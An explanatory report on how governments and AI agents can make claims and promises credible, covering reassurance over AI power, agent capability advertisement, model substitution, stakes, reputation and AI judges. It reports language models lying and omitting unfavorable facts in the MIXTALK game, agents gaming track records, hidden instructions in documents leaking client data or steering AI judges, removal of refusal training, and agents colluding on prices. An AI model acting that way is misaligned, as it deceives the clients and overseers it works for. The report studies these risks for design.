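An aggressive government would accept a sunk cost of up to 60 to avoid an early war, while a restrained one would accept only 10. Sunk costs can't show which kind a government is, because an aggressive government posing as restrained gains more from being believed. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

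If the penalty is large enough, aggressive and peaceful governments both accept it. In this pooling equilibrium, the rival can't tell which type it faces, but peace holds because the penalty deters even an aggressive government from using its advantage. An aggressive government would refuse the penalty, and so reveal itself, only if it preferred an early war to leaving that advantage unused.

A penalty that large is hard to find. A country with overwhelming power might not care about its reputation abroad, and its own voters might approve of the broken promise. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, but they think these would be too small on their own.

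One alternative is a deposit held by a third party, like the deposits that secure Ethereum. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. This cost is reducible and doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. But chips that are valuable today might matter little to a country made rich by powerful AI, and a country able to overpower its rivals might take them back.

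The United States could start with smaller measures. Its AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave, and Congress could demand more say over military action. One past bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition could miss an attack by AI-designed weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. New rules for secret weapons programs could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

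Partial reassurance may be enough, because a rival would be unsure of much besides America's intentions, including whether the United States will become able to overpower it. Suppose the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of being overpowered is above 10%. If it sees a 30% chance that the United States will gain this ability and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it, the combined chance is 15% and the rival attacks. If reassuring measures cut the 50% to 30%, the combined chance would fall to 9% and the rival would wait.

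Even a sincere American government would have trouble promising how its successors would act, or how it would act itself once it had so much more power. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called recent American AI policy volatile after the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, following earlier reversals. Those restrictions concerned an American company, not a foreign rival, but a rival that sees such a policy change within months has less reason to rely on a promise meant to last for decades.

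### When inspection can replace cost

A buyer who can have a car inspected doesn't need a warranty as proof of quality. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that governments and companies urgently need a similar way to show that they and their AI systems are benign, meaning not a significant danger to others. He expects developers who lack such evidence about their rivals to cut corners on safety, for fear that the rivals are doing the same.

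Inspectors can sometimes check whether a country has the means to act on bad intentions, even though they can't see the intentions themselves. Nuclear rivals have let each other inspect weapons sites, and inspectors visit chemical factories without revealing the owners' trade secrets. Advanced AI needs large numbers of chips, which are easier to track than ideas.

Inspection can replace a costly gesture if it is likely to catch a violation while others can still respond. In the previous example, suppose the United States promises not to build the AI that would give it such an advantage, and an aggressive government considers building it in secret. Success would gain it 50, and discovery would start a war in which it lost 10. It can't expect to gain by cheating if the chance of discovery is at least 83%. An honest government would need to pay only for the inspections, rather than for a gesture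 large enough to deter an aggressor.

Brundage proposes rewards for whistleblowers anywhere in the world who report secret data centers or false claims. If 200 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. Whistleblowing may therefore become less reliable if AI agents do work that would otherwise require more people.

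Patell and Guest point out that a rival would need to verify both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that no others exist. Proving the second could require tracking much of the computing power in the country.

Inspection also reveals information that the inspected party would rather keep secret. Showing a rival why a model is safe may help the rival build a better one, and a company that discloses more than its competitors may lose business to them. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns of tensions between transparency, privacy and security. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without publishing the evidence, which is roughly what METR did at Anthropic. Rivals could also exchange information gradually as trust grows, or a law could require every company to disclose the same facts so that openness puts none at a disadvantage.

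Some of these methods need testing before anyone relies on them. Brundage takes as his model an experiment in which American and Soviet scientists jointly tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. He also cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker cheated on tests of technology much simpler than AI. Anyone with a copy of an AI model's internal settings can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so inspectors would have to check that the model in use was still the one they had tested.

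## How could an AI agent prove what it can do?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, and it can pass part of a task to another agent. Suppose an agent reviewing a contract needs a summary of the clauses on who compensates whom. It searches a public registry and finds fifty agents that list contract summaries as a skill. The one it picks returns a clear summary within seconds, but that agent runs on a cheap model that mixes up the parties, and nothing in the summary reveals the mistake. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) uses a case like this to argue that reliable agents have the same problem as owners of good used cars.

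### What an advertisement leaves out

Two common standards for connecting agents are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A). Both let an agent publish what it does and how to call it. According to Mittal, neither has a field for how often the agent's answers are right, which inputs it handles badly, what evidence supports the claim or when that evidence expires. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which documents one version of A2A, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". The publisher can sign the description digitally, which shows where it came from but not whether it is true.

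The public MCP Registry makes publishers prove that they own the name they use. Under its *Moderation Policy*, it removes spam and malware but leaves "low-quality or buggy servers" in place.

Many entries may not lead to a working agent. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on blockchains, which had more than 170,000 registrations by May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of entries had a valid description with at least one working address. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 entries, almost half of all entries there.

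### How unreliable agents drive out reliable ones

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how hidden quality can destroy a market. In the used-car example, buyers who can't tell good cars (peaches) from bad ones (lemons) offer $7,500 for any car. An owner who values a peach at $8,000 won't sell it for $7,500. Buyers then realize that only lemons are for sale and offer $6,000.

The same can happen to agents, because reliability costs money. Suppose a reliable agent spends 80 cents per summary and gets 92% of them right, while an unreliable one spends 30 cents and gets 55% right. A correct summary is worth $1 to the caller, and a wrong one is worth nothing. If half of the agents are reliable, a caller who can't tell them apart will pay at most 73.5 cents. Reliable agents lose money at that price, so they leave, and callers will then pay no more than 55 cents.

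Mittal adds that providers may never invest in reliability, since an agent that improves earns no more than one that only claims to have improved.

Errors also build up when agents delegate to each other. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 61%

of the time. If a check at each step caught half of the errors in time to correct them, the figure would rise to 79%. Both calculations assume that the agents fail independently. Agents built on the same model may fail on the same tasks, which makes the chain more reliable than 61% but makes a second opinion less useful.

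Mittal proposes making a false claim cost the sender more to sustain than the sender gains from it. This is the half of the credibility condition that applies to dishonest senders.

In Mittal's simulation, overclaiming almost disappears once it costs more than it gains. But the simulation contains no language models, and Mittal chose every provider's reliability in advance, so it illustrates the argument but does not test it. Mittal has not measured the scheme on a live network.

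### Paying, and proving that a model is there

An agent could burn money or solve a proof-of-work puzzle to back up its claim. This proves that its owner has resources, but an unreliable agent's owner may have them too. Like the maker of the cheaply produced soft drink, the unreliable agent may even find it easier to pay. If callers think it is reliable and pay 92 cents per summary, it makes a profit of 62 cents on each one, while a reliable agent makes 12 cents.

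Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, use computation for a narrower purpose, to show that a visitor to a website is an AI agent. Some websites now welcome agents but want to keep out simple scripts, which can submit junk at almost no cost. In their scheme, the website picks some facts at random, inserts them into a story of about 600 to 1,100 words and asks a question about it. The website calculates the answer directly from the facts, while the visitor has to work it out from the story.

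Xu and Li gave the same 100 questions to eight language models and two scripts. The models got 96.5% right and used an average of 1,647 tokens (pieces of words) per question. A script that looked for words near the question's keywords got 21% right, and one that searched for fixed patterns got 4%.

A script with a 21% chance of passing on each try would have about a 90% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. If a website instead required three correct answers in a row, the script's chance would fall to about 1% per attempt, but the website would also reject about 10% of models.

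Passing the test shows that a language model took part, but it is little evidence that the model can summarize a contract. A visitor can also use a model to pass the test and then let a script take over, which spreads the cost of passing over thousands of requests. If the story templates leak, someone could write a script to solve them. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) criticizes earlier tests of this kind because a short program that forwards each question to a hosted model would pass.

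Xu and Li also tried to recognize agents from how they browsed a shopping website. Their four classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average, but the data covered only three agent programs and twelve people.

### Testing the skill itself

A caller can screen an agent by giving it tasks with known answers before trusting it with real work. Screening tests skill better than intentions, because an agent that can't follow a contract can't pass just by trying, while one that plans to cheat later can still behave well during the test.

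Screening also works when agents are wrong about their own ability, because a test's result doesn't depend on what the agent believes. In signaling models, senders know their own type, but Mittal notes that language models judge their own competence poorly. A penalty for failure wouldn't deter an agent that wrongly expects to succeed.

One question isn't enough, because even an unreliable agent is often right. The table uses the two levels of reliability from the earlier example.

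| Test | Chance that a reliable agent passes | Chance that an unreliable agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task | 92% | 55% |
| 10 tasks, at least 9 correct | 81% | 2% |
| 20 tasks, at least 16 correct | 98% | 2% |

If agents can retake the test with new tasks, charging a fee for each attempt makes passing more expensive for unreliable agents. At $1 per attempt, passing the ten-task test costs a reliable agent $1.23 on average and an unreliable one about $43. If being trusted is worth, say, $20, only the reliable agent can expect to gain by taking the test, so the test separates the two.

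Good tests are expensive to write, and they stop working if the answers leak. An agent's owner may recognize a test and use a better model to take it. For some work, such as advice on whether to settle a lawsuit, nobody has a list of correct answers.

### Who vouches for the tester?

An agent could publish its own test results so that callers don't have to test it themselves. In Mittal's design, the agent might advertise that it is about 91% reliable on a named benchmark, that its accuracy falls on documents longer than about 8,000 tokens, and that the result is valid for thirty days. If anyone can repeat the test, an agent that makes up its score risks being caught.

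But a true score can mislead. An agent's owner can run many benchmarks and publish only the best result, or train the model on the test questions. Records of real work can mislead too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy tasks. Suppose agent A gets 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones right, while agent B gets 98% and 80%. If A takes only easy tasks and B takes equal numbers of both, A has the better record, 95% against 89%, even though B is better at both kinds of task.

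An independent tester could choose the tasks and sign a statement of the result, called an attestation. Many callers could then rely on one careful test, but they would have to trust the tester. Mittal proposes that testers publish full transcripts in a permanent public log, so that others can rerun the tests and expose invented results. A tester could also put up money that it would lose if its results proved false.

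Callers can also compare the tester's predictions with their own experience. An agent that was 92% reliable would get six or fewer of its first ten tasks right less than 1% of the time, so a caller who saw that result would have good reason to doubt the attestation. This only works if the caller can tell which answers are right. Mittal concedes that a corrupt tester could profit until callers had seen enough results, and that a public log wouldn't expose a tester who chose tasks that made the agent look good.

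*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that many practical fixes for reputation systems create trusted authorities, which blockchain agent registries were supposed to make unnecessary. These attestations are also still mostly at the planning stage. ERC-8004 includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on any of the three blockchains they studied.

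### Which model is answering?

A company can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's advertisement, so last week's test results may describe a model the agent no longer uses. Mittal suggests that evidence should expire whenever the model changes, but a company secretly cutting costs has no reason to announce the change. A caller could guard against this by mixing test tasks with real ones at unpredictable times.

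Callers could also try to identify the model from its answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) for 24 models sold through three services that resell access without the developers' permission. Eleven failed the identification test, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from those of the official versions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% of questions right on a medical benchmark through the official service, but only about 37% through the resellers.

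*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama, Meta's freely available model, gave answers that didn't match the original model's. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, since the provider may have compressed the model or changed its settings.

Tests can identify models accurately when the models are very different. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a method that told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. But the paper cites a study that found software tests unreliable at detecting subtle substitutions.

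A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts one request in ten, ten test questions have a 35% chance of all reaching the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method for detecting such partial substitution. Honest changes to a model's settings tend to affect all of its answers, while partial substitution produces a few answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model. In tests on real services and artificial mixtures, the method detected low rates of substitution with few questions.

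Even a perfect identification wouldn't prove that the agent is good at its job, because its performance also depends on its instructions and tools.

### How language models treat evidence

Good evidence is useful only if the receiving agent knows how to use it. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests this with a game called MIXTALK. One language model is given 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and tries to make a favorable impression on a second model, which has to estimate all the facts. The second model can check claims about half of them, but its checks are limited in number and each has a cost. The sender incurs a cost for every claim, and a penalty if a check proves that it lied.

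Five models played both roles in 30 versions of the game. The scores below estimate each model's strength in each role, and higher is better.

| Model | As sender | As receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.38 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.07 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. This fits four of the five models, but GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, and five models are too few to establish a general rule. It estimated the facts almost as accurately as the others, but did badly as a receiver largely because it spent two to four times as much on checks.

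Two other versions of the game, with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver, varied how much the receiver could verify. When claims were free and the receiver couldn't check them, Grok lied much more and the receiver's estimates were least accurate. This version removed both the price of making claims and the threat of a check, so it doesn't show which had kept Grok more honest. When the receiver could see the truth about anything Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped lying and left out unfavorable facts instead.

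Language models can also overlook an obvious signal. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 act as buyers and sellers of expert services. Each buyer had a big or a small problem but didn't know which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed either kind.

In one version, sellers had to charge for the treatment they provided, so their prices revealed their incentives. A seller who charged 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one made a profit of 1 either way and had no reason to cheat. One who charged 4 and 7 made more from the cheap treatment. But buyers looked at how low the prices were and ignored the profit margins. Over repeated rounds, this version worked no better than a market without rules. Making sellers liable for solving the problem did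 work, at least in single-round games, because buyers no longer had to interpret the prices.

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) had GPT-4.1 play both a trader and the risk manager whose approval the trader needed. The trader could submit a trade alone or add claims that the manager could check, such as "risk is within the limit". In borderline cases that complied with the rules, the manager approved more than 96% of trades with claims and at most 9% of those without.

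Bańka and Chudziak attribute the difference to the claims being checkable. But approval was just as high when the manager never checked anything, and the manager's rules required it to reject most borderline trades that came without claims. The experiment also lacked a comparison with ordinary written explanations, so the extra information alone might explain the difference.

The experiment is also weak evidence that the threat of an audit deters lying. If the trader gains 1 when a lie succeeds and loses 2 when the manager catches it, lying pays unless the chance of getting caught is at least one third. If the gain is 2 and the loss is 1, the chance must be at least two thirds. The manager audited only 30% of trades in both cases, yet just 0.2% and 0.4% of approved trades broke the rules. Something other than the expected penalty probably kept the trader within the limits.

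Agents may also want a badge because other agents have it. Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 model to simulate 50 shoppers in Los Angeles (*A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*). Over five days, the agents bought food, gadgets, clothes and accessories. In some runs they also went on first dates, where each could see something the other was wearing.

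| Condition | Share of purchases that were status goods |
|---|---|
| No dates | 21% |
| Dates, and prices could rise | 35% |
| Dates, but prices stayed at their starting level | 48% |

Dates also increased purchases of luxury brands the researchers had invented, from 18% to 29%, so the agents weren't just repeating what they had learned about Chanel or Rolex in training. Cross and colleagues conclude that seeing and discussing the goods, rather than high prices, drove demand.

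The result shows that rising prices weren't needed, but it doesn't rule out costly signaling. A Chanel handbag was still expensive at its starting price, and more agents could afford one when the price didn't rise. The simulation also measured what agents bought, not whether their dates could tell from a handbag who was rich.

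## How could an AI agent make its promises believable?

An agent that passes a test on contract summaries could still sell the contracts to a competitor. The test shows what the agent can do, but a client who hands over documents or money also needs to know whether it will cheat when it could gain from doing so. The agent's owner can make a promise more believable by arranging to lose something if the agent breaks it.

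### How large must the stake be?

Suppose the owner deposits a stake, S, with a third party before each job. Cheating would bring a gain of g, with a chance q of getting caught. An owner who gets caught loses the stake and a reputation worth R in future business. Honesty pays when

q(S + R) ≥ g.

Suppose the owner would gain $100 by cheating (g), has a 50% chance of getting caught (q), and would lose $30 worth of reputation if caught (R). The expected loss from reputation alone is only $15, so the owner would cheat. To prevent that, the stake has to be at least $170, because 0.5 × (170 + 30) = 100. If the chance of getting caught were only 10%, the stake would have to be at least $970.

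Honest owners get their stakes back, but they can't use the money in the meantime, and a judge may take it by mistake. If an honest owner has a chance w of losing the stake wrongly, the condition becomes

(q − w)(S + R) ≥ g.

With w at 1%, the stake rises to about $174. Mistakes then cost an honest owner about $2 per job on average, and locking up the stake for a week costs another 17 cents if the money could have earned 5% a year. A cheat loses $102 on average, about 46 times the honest owner's total cost. The equilibrium cost is low even though lying is expensive, because owners who keep their word usually get the stake back.

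Like the penalties that could restrain an aggressive government, a stake protects the client without proving that the owner was honest to begin with.

### Cheap names

Reputation deters cheating only if a bad one is hard to escape. If an owner can register a new agent for a few cents, the only penalty for cheating is having to build up a good reputation again.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem with a game in which players repeatedly meet random partners. If both players cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. Everyone can see the record of past play under each name.

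If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and cooperation lasts. But if players can change names freely, a player can cheat, gain an extra payoff of 1 and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts.

One solution is to impose dues on newcomers. Newcomers cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them, which makes starting again under a new name unattractive. If players stay for ten rounds on average, established players need to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. This lowers each player's total payoff by about 0.53 out of 10. If players stay for only four rounds, the loss is 0.57 out of 4. Easily replaced names may therefore do more harm in a market full of short-lived agents.

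Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can do significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Players could trust newcomers if everyone threatened to stop cooperating after a single offense, but then one mistake or one vandal would end all cooperation.

An entry fee can replace the dues and let players trust newcomers immediately. But a fee large enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick also considered a bond that players forfeit for misbehaving, and noted that it requires a central authority to decide who has misbehaved.

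Their preferred solution was to give each person one permanent pseudonym per market, an early version of the personhood credentials described above. With AI agents, the limit would have to apply to owners, because they can make as many agents as they like.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

A better reputation brings an agent more business, so it has more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) built a model to find out which effect is stronger.

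Suppose an agent earns a 6% fee each period on the money it handles and could steal 70% of that money. The agent's owner values all present and future fees at ten times one period's fee. Starting again under a new name costs $500, and the example ignores what the new name would earn.

| Money handled per period | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and starting again | Better choice for the owner |
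|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $600 | $200 | Honesty |
| $3,000 | $1,800 | $1,600 | Honesty |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,500 | Stealing |

Each extra dollar of business adds 60 cents to the value of honesty and 70 cents to the value of theft, so a client who trusts this agent with a large sum because it was honest with small ones is making a mistake. If the owner were patient enough to value the fees at 20 times one period's fee, each extra dollar would add $1.20 to the value of honesty, and a better reputation would make the agent more trustworthy.

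A stake can reverse the result in the last row by making honesty worth more than stealing. If the owner must deposit 20% of the money handled, stealing is worth $4,500. Honesty is worth $5,400 if locking up the deposit costs 3% per period.

An honest owner bears the cost of locking up a deposit for as long as the agent operates, while a thief loses the deposit once. If locking up a dollar costs more than a dollar in total, raising the deposit can make cheating more tempting. In the simplest version of their model, Gatta and colleagues assume that honest work stays profitable, so a larger deposit never turns an honest agent into a cheat. They leave open what happens when the deposit is so large that honest work becomes unprofitable.

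Stakes can also reduce the quality of honest work. They make additional business less profitable, so an owner has less reason to spend money on better service to attract it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on it. Their results come from theory and numerical calculations, without data from real agents.

### Registries, escrow and limits on losses

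*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain markets listed more than 550,000 agents by October 2026. Many use the ERC-8004 standard, which includes a registry where clients can leave feedback.

Xiong and colleagues found that this feedback is a poor basis for trust. The rules stop owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. At least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain had no evidence of a payment or a task. A single top rating, which cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents, was enough to lift the median agent's score above 90 out of 100. The threat of losing a reputation does almost nothing to deter an owner who can rebuild it for 5 cents.

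Xiong and colleagues also flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably coordinated, because their accounts got their first funds from the same source. A shared source of funds doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts. But without the flagged reviewers, 87% of the rated agents on one blockchain, Base, would have no valid feedback.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard lets an owner transfer an AI agent's identity to someone else, so a dishonest buyer could acquire a good reputation. The standard also leaves penalties to other systems.

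Escrow reduces what an agent can gain by cheating. *ERC-8183*, a draft standard by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), describes a smart contract that holds the client's payment until an evaluator approves the work, so an agent can't take the money and deliver nothing. However, refunding a 92-cent fee doesn't compensate a client whose confidential contract has leaked.

A bond can cover larger losses. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a system, not yet in use, in which agents deposit a bond before accepting high-risk tasks. An agent would forfeit its bond if an independent AI overseer found its actions malicious or negligent. The system would also link every agent, including those created by other agents, to a verified legal owner. An owner could then be sued for more than the bond and couldn't escape a bad record by choosing a new name.

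AgentValve instead limits how much clients can lose. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of agents with enough unused trust connects the client to the provider. A bad review permanently uses up the trust behind that payment. Suppose only two links, each worth $10, connect honest agents to a group of fake ones. The honest agents can lose at most $20 in total, however many names the group uses. If this cut the gain from cheating in the first example from $100 to $20, a stake of $10 would be enough instead of $170.

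Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on artificial data and on a network based on eight months of Ethereum transactions. Losses stayed within the limit even with 10,000 fake identities. Approving a common payment cost 4 to 21 cents, which would add 4% to 23% to the price of a 92-cent summary. The system needs some trusted agents to start with, and new providers pay one of them for their first link, much like the dues newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's game.

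### Copies and owners

Ten copies of an agent can work under one name at the same time. If a single $170 stake covers all of them, cheating on ten jobs at once gains $1,000 and costs at most $200. A shared stake of about $971 would prevent this if each offense had an independent 50% chance of being discovered, because at least one of the ten almost certainly would be. That is less than the $1,700 needed for ten separate stakes, but the shared stake still has to grow with the amount of work in progress.

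Copies also complicate reputation. If they run the same software, one copy's failure is evidence about the others. But the record is attached to the agent's name, so an owner can run the same software under a name with no bad record, or replace the software and keep a good name.

The owner loses the stake, which gives the owner a reason to choose the agent carefully and supervise it, but the agent may not respond to the penalty. For example, hidden instructions in a document could trick it into leaking a client's data, however much its owner stands to lose. If the owner can't prevent such accidents, the stake can still compensate the client, but it no longer works as a deterrent.

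### Promises written in code

Software can also make a promise in code that its partner can read. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) credits the idea to Tennenholtz, who introduced "program equilibrium" in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before it acts. According to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the programs are in equilibrium when neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

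Suppose two players face Friedman and Resnick's payoffs and both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat." Each earns 1. A player who submits anything else gets cheated and earns at most 0. Two strangers can therefore cooperate in a single meeting without a reputation or a stake, and the promise costs an honest player almost nothing.

Requiring identical code is fragile, because even an extra space would end cooperation. A program called DupocBot is more flexible. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise cheats. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that two copies of DupocBot can find the proof and cooperate if they search long enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked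 proofs of the outcome for every pair of programs in a set of eight that includes DupocBot.

Reading code has been harder in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes a 2013 tournament in which analyzing other programs was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models may be better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, they wrote programs that analyzed an opponent's code and adapted to it.

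An agent built on a language model is much harder to read than these programs. Its behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, and a partner who saw them all still couldn't tell whether the agent would take a bribe. A short program that restricts the agent is more useful, because a partner can check it without understanding the model. For example, the program might allow payments only to approved accounts.

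The partner must also know that the agent is running the code it has shown. A blockchain contract solves this for simple rules, because anyone can read the code and check its results. For other programs, Ethereum's ERC-8004 lists several options:

- Other participants can rerun the job, with stakes that they lose for false reports.
- A protected part of a computer chip can sign a statement about the program it is running, which requires trust in the chip's maker.
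- A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer. This requires less trust but much more computing.

Even then, the proof covers only one program. The owner could give a copy of a client's documents to a different program on another computer, unless the client encrypts them so that only the approved program can open them. Readable promises can also harm outsiders, since two sellers' agents could use them to keep prices high.

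### Who decides whether an agent broke its promise?

Proof-of-stake software can detect two conflicting signatures, but not a careless contract summary. Some disputes can be reduced to a calculation. A developer in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004* describes a system in which a worker deposits collateral and anyone can challenge the result. The two sides repeatedly narrow their disagreement until only one step of the computation is left to check. Eleven rounds are enough for a computation of 4 billion steps. This procedure can show that the worker ran the agreed program, but not that the program's summary is accurate.

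Under ERC-8183, one evaluator decides whether to accept the work, and the client can be that evaluator. A client in that role could read good work, reject it and get a refund. Even an independent evaluator can hurt the provider by doing nothing, because the client can get the money back after the deadline. A bond paid to the injured party creates a similar problem, since it gives clients a reason to make false accusations. Paying the bond into an insurance pool instead removes that reason.

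Tomašev and colleagues expect that complex tasks will need AI judges. They warn that these judges must come from independent bodies and resist manipulation, such as instructions hidden in the work for the judge to follow.

Using several judges can reduce errors, depending on how many must agree. A developer reported a test in the discussion of *ERC-8183* in which two of three language models approved a piece of work, but the system rejected it because it required more agreement. Suppose each judge is independently wrong 10% of the time, and an agent loses its stake if the judges reject its work. The table again uses a gain of $100 from cheating and a reputation worth $30.

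| Work passes if | Honest agents punished | Cheats caught | Stake needed | Honest agent's average loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge approves it | 10% | 90% | $95 | $12.50 |
| Two of three judges approve it | 2.8% | 97.2% | $76 | $3 |
| All three judges approve it | 27.1% | 99.9% | $107 | $37 |

Requiring all three AI judges to agree catches almost every cheat, but it costs honest agents 12 times as much as a majority vote does. The extra judges help less if all three tend to make the same mistakes.

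A corrupt judge is harder to deal with. An agent that stands to gain $100 could offer a judge $60 to approve its work. Another developer in the discussion of *ERC-8183* suggests that judges should post stakes too. If a corrupt judge has a 25% chance of exposure, its stake must be at least $240 to offset the $60 bribe. But then someone else has to review the judge's decisions. The same developer suggests assigning judges at random, so that clients can't choose a friendly one. If 10% of judges are corrupt, a random panel of three has a corrupt majority 2.8% of the time.

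According to a post in the discussion of *ERC-8183* (2026), a judge with a stake gave its first verdict in April 2026 and rejected the provider's work. The verdict was on a test network, where tokens normally have no market value, so it showed that the software worked but not that a stake would stop a judge from taking a bribe.
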